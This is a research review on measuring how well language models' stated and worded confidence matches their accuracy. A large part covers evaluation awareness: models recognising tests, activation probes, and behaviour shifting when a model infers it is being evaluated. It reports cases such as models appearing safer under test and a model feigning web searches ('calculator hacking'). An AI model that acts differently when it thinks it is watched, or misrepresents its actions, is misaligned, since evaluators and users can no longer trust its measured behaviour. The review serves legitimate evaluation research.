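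The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models had an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.95 on agent transcripts. AUROC here measures how well a model separates tests from real use, rather than right answers from wrong ones. Later papers give different figures for how well people did at the same task. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819, which may cover only the chat transcripts.

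In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 newer models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

These figures depend on the questions used. Using the same five questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. The figures also depend on which model wrote the replies in the transcript. In one comparison, all six models rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini. A model about to answer a question has only the prompt, so it may be worse at recognising a test than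 these results suggest.

Asking a model about tests also introduces the idea of a test, just as asking for its confidence prompts it to assess its answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues included a few indirect questions for this reason, such as whether an interaction seemed to have "emerged naturally". Even so, a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while answering a trivia question.

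Smaller open models are much worse at the task. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best AUROC was 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with an increase of only about 0.07.

### Reading the reasoning and the activations

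Researchers read models' replies and reasoning to see whether the models mention a test without being asked. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) collected 3,000 replies from each of six open models to questions from an honesty benchmark. A grading model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Other settings produce far higher rates. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

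A model may recognise a test even if its output never mentions one, so researchers also train probes on its activations. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations within the pairs as a scale from test-like to use-like. In every model, at least one layer separated real users' messages from the honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. This is a lenient standard, because other layers did worse, and some in the Olmo models fell below chance.

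The probe's score barely predicted which replies would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and a random direction in the activations usually did about as well. But all the prompts came from a benchmark, and nearly all the replies scored zero for awareness, so there was little variation for the probe to predict.

Probes may also respond to the layout of a prompt rather than its purpose. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual requests, and another on all four combinations of format (exam or casual) and purpose (test or ordinary use). The table shows how often each probe, applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, classified a prompt as a test.

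| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests as typed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responded almost entirely to exam format. Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone, without the exam structure, had almost no effect on it. The second probe seems to have learned the difference between testing and use, but its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it may just have learned to recognise each one.

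Nayan and colleagues gave the same four kinds of prompt to open models and asked them directly. The best AUROC was 0.622. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on chat transcripts.

Sensitivity to format undermines the claim that these models know they are being tested. This objection matters less for measuring calibration, because if lettered options or an "Answer:" line change a model's confidence, the benchmark gives the wrong calibration figure for ordinary use whether or not the model has inferred a test.

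### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Evidence is divided on whether models behave differently when they mention being tested. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that whether such remarks appeared in the reasoning had little effect on what open reasoning models did.

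A model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether the test affected its behavior. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied a model trained to add type hints to its code more often in tests than in use. Even when its reasoning contained no detectable mention of a test, it added them 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings. Such unmentioned differences are therefore possible, but the researchers had trained this one into the model.

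The kind of test a prompt appears to be may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when the reasoning described the prompt as a test of ability than when it described the prompt as a test of the model's limits. A trivia question is more likely to look like a test of ability, so findings from safety tests may not carry over to calibration.

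### Exam-like wording and GPT-OSS-20B

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, looked directly for changes in behaviour. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording, at medium and high reasoning settings. The table shows how the exam-like wording changed the model's work on mathematics problems, with the medium-setting result first.

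| Exam-like and everyday wording | Replies per condition | Extra characters of reasoning | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful working shown; casual request for the answer | 50 | 363, 296 | +2.0, +12.0 |
| "Your reasoning will be reviewed"; answer only, as briefly as possible | 24 | about 1,300, 1,100 | −4.2, +8.3 |
| Exam headings in Urdu; casual English | 24 | 493, 145 | +8.3, −12.5 |

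Reasoning became longer in every comparison, while accuracy rose in four and fell in two. Each condition had 24 replies, so one reply changes accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and the changes in the last two rows are differences of one to three answers.

The extra length is weak evidence that the model had inferred a test. The exam-like prompts asked it to show its working, and the everyday prompts asked for the answer alone, so a model that was only following instructions would produce the same pattern. A task that asked for academic references had a similar problem. The exam-like prompt required exactly three, while the everyday prompt allowed the model to say it was unsure, which it did in about three quarters of its replies. Permission to abstain could explain this, as it had a large effect in other experiments too.

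Ahmed and colleagues also compared a prompt that praised caution with one that praised confident, concise answers, again with 24 replies per condition. The model hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of replies after praise for caution and in 4.2% after praise for confidence. It made 4 confident errors (wrong answers with neither a hedge nor a refusal) after praise for caution and 8 after praise for confidence. Such praise is an explicit incentive, closer to a stated reward or penalty than to an exam format, because it indicates which style of answer will win approval.

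The hedging percentages compare three or four hedged replies out of 24 with one out of 24. The 95% interval is 7% to 36% for four out of 24, and 1% to 20% for one out of 24. Combining the two reasoning settings gives seven hedged replies out of 48 against two out of 48, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. For confident errors, the counts were 8 out of 24 and 4 out of 24, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time. An experiment would need roughly 120 replies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in hedging as large as the combined one. The results are a reason to run that experiment, but they can't establish that praise changed the model's caution.

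The other figures also suggest that hedging contributed little to the fall in confident errors. The counts of 4 and 8 confident errors best fit the high reasoning setting, where the model gave 5 wrong answers after praise for caution and 8 after praise for competence. If so, three of the four confident errors it avoided were questions it got right, and only one was a wrong answer that it hedged or refused to give. Every reply after praise for caution also passed the study's test for containing only the answer, so the hedging words were probably in the model's reasoning, which a user might never see.

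### Honesty and compliance under different framings

Shifts are larger in studies of honesty, though not always in the expected direction. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) took 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie and had a model rewrite them as messages a user might send. They used a probe from *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* to score how test-like each version was, and compared six models' replies to the original and rewritten prompts. The table gives the change after rewriting, in percentage points.

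| Model | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.3 | −2.7 | +1.3 |

On average, honest replies rose by 12.63 points, deceptive ones fell by 25.49 and refusals rose by 12.82. These averages come from the later version of *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* and match its conference listing, but an earlier version gave different figures. According to the abstract, Claude had the largest fall in deception, but the per-model results show larger falls for Llama and Gemini.

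The models therefore looked less honest on the test-like prompts, whereas models behaving well for an examiner would have looked more honest. However, rewriting the prompts may have changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks why it was missed. Claude replied in character with an excuse about software. In the rewritten version, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended honesty. Playing a liar and advising a real person are different tasks, so a model could give both replies without recognising a test.

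Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 open models, with and without an added statement about the situation, and had another model judge whether each reply complied. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful because both statements stressed that the reply mattered, rather than because they were told they would be graded.

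The effect of a framing also varied widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical changed average compliance by only 0.1 points, but raised it by 30.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant change, but only one did when a simpler grader that looked for key phrases was used.

A model can refuse fewer harmful requests without complying with more of them. In a separate test of a small DeepSeek model on 2,587 pairs of prompts, calling the task hypothetical cut outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because ambiguous replies replaced most of the lost refusals. Similarly, a calibration study could be wrong to treat a drop in abstentions as a rise in confident answers, because the model may only have become vaguer.

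Nayan and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less affected by framing, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This was the only significant result among 15 correlations between six measures of evaluation awareness and its effects. A high score for detecting tests is therefore no reason to expect a large change in behaviour.

### Calibration under an exam format

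None of these studies measured how well a model's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy. No published experiment appears to have measured ECE or AUROC for stated confidence while changing only an implicit test cue. Nayan and colleagues use ECE, but for judgements about whether a transcript came from a test. *ConfidenceBench* acknowledges that stated probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt, but it does not test how much.

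Kim and Kang's prompt comparison comes closest to testing this effect. It compared a plain question with an instruction to give a short guess, neither of which mentions confidence or scoring. Switching between the two changed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better in 4 of 20 combinations of model and dataset by ECE, and in 3 by AUROC. But only the token probabilities could change, so the result can't show whether the format would affect a model's stated confidence.

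Other parts of a conversation can affect calibration. In *AssertBench* (2025), a user told the model that a statement was correct or incorrect. Calibration error differed between the best and worst framing by about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 68 for OpenAI's o3-mini. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a user tried to talk the model into another answer. The ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for token probabilities, and stayed at about 0.2 for P(True). A study of exam format should therefore measure more than one kind of confidence. Exam format may well have a much smaller effect, though, because the layout of a question, unlike a user's claim, has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

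Training could make a model treat exam questions differently, although the direction is hard to predict. If developers reward right answers to benchmark questions and give nothing for abstaining, a model may learn to guess whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark. If they train it to state calibrated confidence on the same kind of question, its stated confidence may be more accurate on those questions than on others. Both could happen in one model, which would then abstain less on exam-like prompts but state its confidence more accurately when asked.

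An exam layout may also have no effect on stated confidence, and there are good reasons to expect this. A request for a score from 0 to 100 already makes a prompt look like a test, so the layout may add little. Hedging and abstention can be measured without such a request, so the layout has more chance of affecting them. The plain question may also look like a test. Few users need to know who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and a model may recognise a benchmark question even when someone types it casually. A study could then find no difference between the layouts simply because both looked like tests.

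Lettered options are the most familiar exam cue but a poor choice for an experiment, because they make guessing easier. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers, guesses the rest and always states 60% confidence. If its guesses at open questions are always wrong, its accuracy is 40% and its ECE is 0.20. With four options, a quarter of its guesses are right, so accuracy rises to 55% and ECE falls to 0.05. Calibration appears to improve even though the model's stated confidence hasn't changed.

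An open question avoids this problem. The experimenter could present it as a user would type it, as "Question 12 of 50" followed by "Answer:", and as "Row 12 of 50" followed by "Entry:" in a spreadsheet that someone is filling in. Because the exam and spreadsheet versions are equally rigid and both invite a bare name, a difference between them would be better evidence of an exam effect than a difference between either one and the typed question. The experimenter should run each version first without asking for confidence, to compare how often the model abstains and how often its repeated answers agree, and then while asking for confidence, to compare ECE and AUROC.

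The experimenter could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to rate how likely each prompt is to have come from a test. If the exam version changes confidence but both versions are rated equally likely, the layout is probably affecting confidence for some reason other than revealing a test. If confidence changes most on the questions where the exam version is rated much more likely to be a test, it is more plausible that recognizing the test caused the change, but the experimenter would still have to check that those questions are not just harder.

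## Measuring confidence as it appears in ordinary use

Someone who types "who got the ieee rosenblatt award in 2010" can judge the model's confidence only from the wording of the reply and the fact that the model answered. Kalai and colleagues want evaluations to state their scoring rules, but they acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. They would also like evaluations to handle replies such as "I would guess...", whose hedging is lost when replies are graded only as right, wrong or abstained.

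An experimenter can study the confidence a model shows in ordinary use without adding anything to the user's question. The experimenter can score the hedges in the reply, ask readers how sure it sounds, ask the model to rate its confidence numerically in a separate copy of the conversation, ask the same question many times, or use questions from real users. These methods measure different things, so it helps to combine them.

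### Turning hedges into probabilities

The easiest method is to collect replies to plain questions, convert their hedges to probabilities, and compare those probabilities with how often the replies are right. Tao and colleagues gave each sentence a single score, such as 60 out of 100 for one beginning "I believe". *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) treats each phrase as a spread of probabilities, because one reader may take "maybe" to mean 30% and another 70%. The paper fits curves called beta distributions to surveys of how people understand each phrase, including a survey of radiologists. "Maybe" could be Beta(2,2), a symmetrical hump centered on 50%.

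Each reply then counts partly towards several confidence bins. With four bins of equal width, a reply saying "maybe" counts 0.16 towards the lowest bin, 0.34 towards each of the middle two and 0.16 towards the highest. If $w_{nm}$ is the share of reply $n$ that falls in bin $m$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy in the bin is

$$\mathrm{acc}(B_m)=\frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

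Expected calibration error (ECE) means something different when a hedge is treated as a distribution instead of a single probability. Suppose a model says "maybe" every time and is right half the time. If "maybe" always means 50%, ECE is 0. If "maybe" is instead a Beta(2,2) distribution, ECE is about 0.19 with narrow bins, because confidence runs from near 0% to near 100% while accuracy is 50% in every bin. That is a reasonable penalty for vagueness, but the result can't be compared with an ECE calculated from percentages. A study that compares hedges with stated numbers should therefore also report ECE with each phrase set to its average value.

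Readers disagree widely about how much confidence a hedge expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer seemed to express. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Ordinary readers probably disagree more, because the researchers excluded anyone whose ranges clashed badly with the intended strength of a phrase, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident phrases, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident ones, so a table of confidence values for English hedges will not work for other languages.

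Most studies now use a language model to score how sure a sentence sounds. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) tested such a judge on 1,760 sentences, 110 for each of 16 hedges that people had already rated, and its scores followed the human ratings closely. But each sentence contained only one known hedge, while a real reply may begin "I'm fairly sure" and end "but check this". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averages the scores of several models to handle such mixtures. It also instructs the models to judge only the wording, because a model that recognized a wrong answer might otherwise rate the sentence as less sure than it sounds.

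The main weakness of scoring hedges is that most replies have none. The result can therefore depend more on the confidence assigned to plain statements, which a list of hedges does not supply, than on all the values for "maybe" and "probably" together. If a model is right in 80% of its plain statements, it looks overconfident by 20 points when a plain statement counts as 100% sure, but by only 5 when it counts as 85%. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones such as "It's definitely", so 100% may be closer than 85% to how users treat them.

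### Asking readers how sure a reply sounds

Readers can supply the missing confidence value. The experimenter shows people a question and the model's reply, but not the right answer, and asks how likely the reply is to be right. The average of their estimates is the confidence the reply conveys, including any effect of its length, detail and tone.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a GPT-4o model answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence before it wrote the explanations, using the probability of the chosen letter for the exam questions and P(True) for the trivia.

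Readers overestimated the accuracy of the models' default explanations, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence did. The researchers call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. In a second experiment, they varied the length of the explanation and whether it opened with low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the confidence of the opening to the model's own.

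The size of the calibration gap is hard to generalize to ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, so the samples contained many more doubtful answers than usual, and only 63% of the trivia answers were right. If a model normally gets 85% of trivia questions right, readers who correctly expect that would look overconfident by 22 points on this sample. The discrimination gap and the effect of length are safer to generalize, because neither depends on readers guessing the overall accuracy of an unusual set of questions.

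A reader's estimate also depends on what the reader knows. Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions that most participants could not answer unaided, so they depended on the wording. In ordinary use, people sometimes know enough to spot an error. Another approach is to measure whether readers rely on a reply. Rathi and colleagues showed people hard geography questions with the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. This is closer to the decision a user faces, but people's choices depend on how much trouble it would be to look the answer up as well as on how sure the reply sounds.

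### Asking for a number in a separate branch

An experimenter who wants a number can get one without letting the request affect the answer:

1. Send the question as a user would type it, and save the reply.
2. Copy the conversation, and add a message to the copy such as "How likely is your answer to be right, from 0 to 100?"
3. Record the number and discard the copy.
4. If the conversation has further turns, continue from the original.

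This is a stricter version of asking in a second turn, because the request doesn't affect later replies either. Steyvers and colleagues did something similar with the trivia questions, having the model answer first and judge the answer in another prompt. The crossword study *Darmok* found that asking for a number rarely changes the answer. Other requests can change it. In preliminary experiments for *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt that asked for hedges also improved accuracy. An experimenter who put that instruction in the user's prompt would be measuring hedges on more accurate answers than users normally get.

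The branch gives a confidence for the exact answer the user would see, but the user never sees the number. The request for a confidence is still a cue, and the number needs the same checks for spread, discrimination and stability as any other stated confidence. The number is most useful when compared with the wording of the answer. If the number separates right answers from wrong ones and the hedges do not, the model can produce a useful warning but leaves it out of ordinary replies.

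The reply's wording may affect the confidence the model then states, since a model that has just written "probably" might choose 70% to be consistent. To check, the experimenter can make a second copy of the conversation in which the reply contains only the answer. If the model gives different numbers in the two copies, the hedge has affected its stated confidence.

### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

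Agreement among repeated answers to the ordinary prompt needs no request for confidence at all. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, used this to test whether models hedge when their answers vary. For each reply they collected 20 more answers to the same question, and defined the model's confidence in its answer $A$ as the share of those answers $A_i$ that did not contradict it:

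$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\mathbf{1}[A\text{ contradicts }A_i]$$

A judge model scored how decisive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a one-claim reply is 1 minus the gap between that score and the model's confidence in the answer. For example, a reply that sounds 100% sure scores 0.6 if the model's confidence is 60%. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts on whether answers contradicted each other by labeling 100 examples themselves. Confidence scores based on their labels had a correlation of 0.97 with those based on the judge's verdicts.

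With a standard prompt, none of the five models hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. The prompt asked for one full sentence and used a "Question" and "Answer" layout, so it was not quite what a user would type. But when the researchers asked the models to hedge, the hedging was still only weakly related to confidence. The table gives the researchers' overall score, which averages faithfulness with equal weight on every level of confidence, so that a model does not score well just because it is usually sure. Natural Questions is a set of questions that real users asked.

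| Model | PopQA, standard | PopQA, told to hedge | PopQA, told to hedge, with examples | Natural Questions, standard | Natural Questions, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

These models are old, but newer ones seem to do little better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 on the same scale and treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence.

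That baseline is too low. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, but a model that hedged every answer to sound 50% sure would score 0.75 while also ignoring its confidence, because the average distance between 50% and a confidence spread evenly from 0% to 100% is 25 points. That beats every score in the table. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore mean that a model hedges more in general, without matching its hedges to its confidence any better. Yona and colleagues avoided this mistake by also plotting decisiveness against confidence for two of their best results, and the correlation was weak. The same check matters in training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model to hedge in line with its uncertainty and evaluates it with this score, which on its own could reward a model for hedging everything.

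Agreement between answers also has limits as a measure of confidence. If a model gives the same answer 70% of the time, agreement measured from 20 samples is typically off by about 10 percentage points. A misconception can produce the same wrong answer every time, so a reply can accurately reflect the model's uncertainty and still mislead the reader. The experimenter also has to grade the answers to find out whether the wording is calibrated.

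Terranova and colleagues compared the main signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, hedges and, last, stated numbers. This is some evidence that, at least on multiple-choice questions, a number the model gives on request can be less well calibrated than its hedges.

### One reply measured three ways

Suppose a model answers the question about the 2010 award with "It was probably Michio Sugeno." In a pilot study, readers took "probably" to mean 70% on average, so the wording conveys 70% confidence.

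The experimenter sends the same question 20 more times. Nine replies name Sugeno, seven name someone else and four say "I don't know". Among the replies that give a name, agreement is 9/16, or 56%. The formula used by Yona and colleagues would give 65% if applied literally, because "I don't know" does not contradict anything. The experimenter should decide in advance how to count such replies. In a separate branch, the model states 90% confidence.

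Sugeno is correct, but one correct answer is consistent with all three figures. The experimenter therefore collects 400 replies that say "probably", each to a different question, and finds that 62% are correct.

| Signal | The Sugeno reply | Average over 400 replies | Difference from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, as readers understand it | 70% | 70% | +8 points |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 56% | 60% | −2 points |
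| Percentage stated on request | 90% | 88% | +26 points |

The accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so the 8-point difference is unlikely to be chance. In this example, a test that reported only the percentage would show the model to be overconfident by 26 points, while someone reading these replies would be misled by only 8.

The result could be very different for replies without a hedge. Suppose there are 3,600 of these, 80% of them are right, and readers give them a 92% chance of being right. Readers would overestimate their accuracy by 12 points, and because these replies make up nine tenths of the total, an analysis of hedged replies alone would miss most of the problem.

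### Confidence over a conversation

Users often ask follow-up questions, and the model's earlier answers may affect how sure it sounds later. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 a question and then sending four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" By the fifth turn, Claude's stated confidence had fallen by an average of 3.2 percentage points, a statistically significant change. The increases for GPT-5.2 (0.7 points) and Gemini (0.1 points) were not significant. Confidence hardly changed on factual questions. Claude's fall came mainly from open-ended questions, on which its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%.

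The study used 15 questions per model in these conversations, five of them factual, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of any drift. The changes in expected calibration error (ECE) are even less reliable. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.355 to 0.629 although its average confidence barely changed, so the verdicts on its answers must have changed. In a control condition, Harshavardhan asked the same question five times in separate conversations, and Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first repetition and the second. A fault in the scoring is a more likely explanation for this fall than learning, because a new conversation contains no trace of the previous one. The paper instead describes the fall as natural improvement that a continuing conversation prevents.

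In a sounder test, the experimenter would copy the conversation after the first, third and fifth turns and ask the model in each copy how likely its original answer is to be right. That answer's grade stays the same, so any change in calibration comes from the model's stated confidence. Readers could also rate how sure the model sounds each time it repeats the answer, because a hedge in the first reply may be gone by the third.

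### Drawing questions from real traffic

All of these methods can use benchmark questions, which may differ from what people ask, so the remaining option is to take the questions from users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed this procedure at OpenAI to predict misbehavior, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to that message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the model misbehaved and, after its release, compared this with how often it misbehaved in real traffic. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations.

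To measure calibration in ordinary use, an experimenter would select user messages that ask for a checkable fact, have the model reply, check whether each claim is correct, and rate how confidently it is worded. This would give a rate that users would recognize, such as the share of claims stated without hedging that are wrong. No published study appears to have done this.

In OpenAI's results for 20 kinds of misbehavior, predictions based on recent traffic differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.75 on average. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, and few came from changes in what users asked. A calibration study would face the same problem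 if the model could search the web in the product but not in the simulation. The model would be right less often in the simulation and might hedge more.

### How developers and institutes compare tests with real use

Real traffic can also show how unusual a test looks. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify whether conversations came from tests. It flagged between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in every group of standard tests, including question-answering tests, but only 5.38% of real ones. The rate for simulated traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic. The model's reasoning often cited obvious features such as exam-style questions. Many of the flagged real conversations came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork. Some ordinary use therefore looks like an exam, and a representative sample should include it.

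In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute separated the task from the setting. The researchers had a model summarize each task in logs of their own staff's work with the coding assistant Claude Code, then ran those tasks in their simulated test environment. When models saw a real log and a simulated one side by side, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The institute's scenarios about sabotaging research still looked more like tests than the real logs did, which seems to be due more to the tasks than to the environment.

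The comparison is weaker because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real logs, while each model judged simulations it had produced itself. A model might label a simulation real because it is written in the model's own style.

Calibration experiments could separate the effect of a benchmark's prompt from the effect of its choice of questions. The experimenter would give a model real questions as users typed them, the same questions in the benchmark's prompt, and the benchmark's own questions in that prompt. If the model abstained on 5%, 12% and 30% of them respectively, the prompt would account for 7 points of the difference and the choice of questions for 18, so rewriting the prompt would not make the benchmark representative of ordinary use.

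Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler check, in which another model searched the reasoning and replies of Beam, the company's open model, for remarks about being tested. Such remarks were about as common in most of the company's safety tests as in replies to deployment prompts, but more common in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. The deployment prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, not from Beam's own users. For trivia questions, this kind of search would probably find almost no such remarks in tests or in ordinary use, because models have little reason to comment on the setting.

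### Questions nobody can check

A grader can easily verify answers to only some of the questions users ask, such as "what's the capital of Kiribati" but not "why does my knee click when I climb stairs". The checkable questions are probably also easier for the model, because a fact that is easy to look up is likely to appear often in its training data.

Suppose a model sounds 90% sure in every reply, and a grader who can check only 30% of the replies finds 90% of those right. The model looks perfectly calibrated on the checked replies. If only 60% of the others are right, overall accuracy is 69%, and the model is overconfident by 21 percentage points. The grader can't rule this out from the checked replies alone, because overall accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

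The experimenter can narrow that range by paying experts to check a small random sample of the difficult replies. If the experts find that 60% of 200 such replies are right (± about 7 points), the overall estimate is 69% ± 5 points. The experts will still be unable to grade some replies, and the report should give the share of these.

### Privacy and access to conversations

Privacy rules also limit the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for questions about their health or finances, so the sample may miss some of the cases where false confidence could do the most harm.

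The researchers removed identifying details automatically and reported only totals. Removing details is sensible, but it can make a factual question unanswerable. If the name is missing from a question such as "when was she born", a model that hedges is reacting to the missing name. A calibration study would have to exclude such questions or grade them, under the provider's own privacy controls, before removing the names.

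Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues based their predictions on WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the predictions were still informative. Outsiders might lose less accuracy in a calibration study, because hedges appear in the reply, while some forms of misbehavior show up only in hidden reasoning. However, the right answer to a question like "who is the prime minister" may have changed since 2023, so the grader needs to know which date the model should assume.

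### Errors in the grading

Benchmarks come with reference answers, but real questions don't, so the grader has to find the answer as well as compare it with the reply. Mistakes are therefore likely to be more common. If a grader marks a share $g$ of right answers wrong and a share $f$ of wrong answers right, the true accuracy $a$ follows from the measured accuracy $m$:

$$a=\frac{m-f}{1-f-g}$$

If a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a measured accuracy of 86%. If that model sounds 90% sure, it will look overconfident by 4 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. The experimenter can estimate both error rates by having people check a few hundred of the grader's verdicts.

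This correction fails if the grader's errors depend on how an answer is worded. Suppose a model gives 1,000 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and hedges in 10% of each, so hedging is unrelated to whether an answer is right. The grader marks 20 of the 100 hedged right answers wrong because they sound unsure, and makes no other mistakes. Hedges now appear in 80 of the 980 answers marked right (8%) and 40 of the 220 marked wrong (18%). The grader's errors alone make the model seem to hedge more than twice as often when it is wrong.

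Two separate graders can prevent this. One sees the claim without its hedges and decides whether it is true. The other sees the wording with the claim replaced by a placeholder, as in "It was probably [name]", and scores how sure it sounds. People should then check random samples of hedged and plain replies separately, because an overall agreement rate could hide a problem that affects only the hedged ones.
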